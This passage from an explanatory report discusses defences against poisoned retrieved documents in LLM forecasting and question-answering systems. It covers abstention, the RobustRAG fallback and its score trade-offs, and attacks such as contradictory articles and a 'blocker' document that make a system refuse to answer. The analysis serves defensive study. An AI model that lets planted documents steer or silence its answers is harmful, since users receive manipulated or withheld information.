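A system could also refuse to forecast, or give a wide range instead of a single number, when the evidence is thin or contradictory. Lu and Zhang recommend widening the uncertainty when separate forecasts disagree, instead of reporting only the median. Neither forecasting paper tested an explicit rule like this, but Zhang and Stadie's defences had a similar side effect because they made more of the forecasts too small to act on.

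One version of RobustRAG includes a tested fallback. If the two leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied, the system ignores the documents and uses the token the model would have chosen without them. On the biography test, a more cautious setting raised Mistral's guaranteed score from about 46 to 51 but lowered its score without an attack from 71 to 63. The fallback suits biographies of people the model already knows about, but would be of little use for events too recent for the model to have learned, such as a merger announced this morning.

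A defence that makes a system abstain more often can look better than it is, because a system that declines to answer cannot give the attacker's answer. Tan and colleagues therefore define a good defence as one that minimises successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a set level.

An attacker may also want the system to stay silent. Zhang and Stadie's pair of contradictory articles didn't achieve this, but they would have silenced a system that abstained whenever its sources disagreed. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier attack on question-answering systems in which a single "blocker" document made the system refuse to answer a particular question.

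Lu and Zhang also propose checking forecasts against prediction markets or crowd estimates, which could help an operator decide when to withhold a forecast. They did not test this either. On their questions, market prices were far more accurate than any of the three forecasters, so a large gap between a forecast and the market price would have been a good reason to suspect the forecast. But many questions have no market, and where one exists, a forecaster that always has to stay close to the price gives users little information beyond the price itself.
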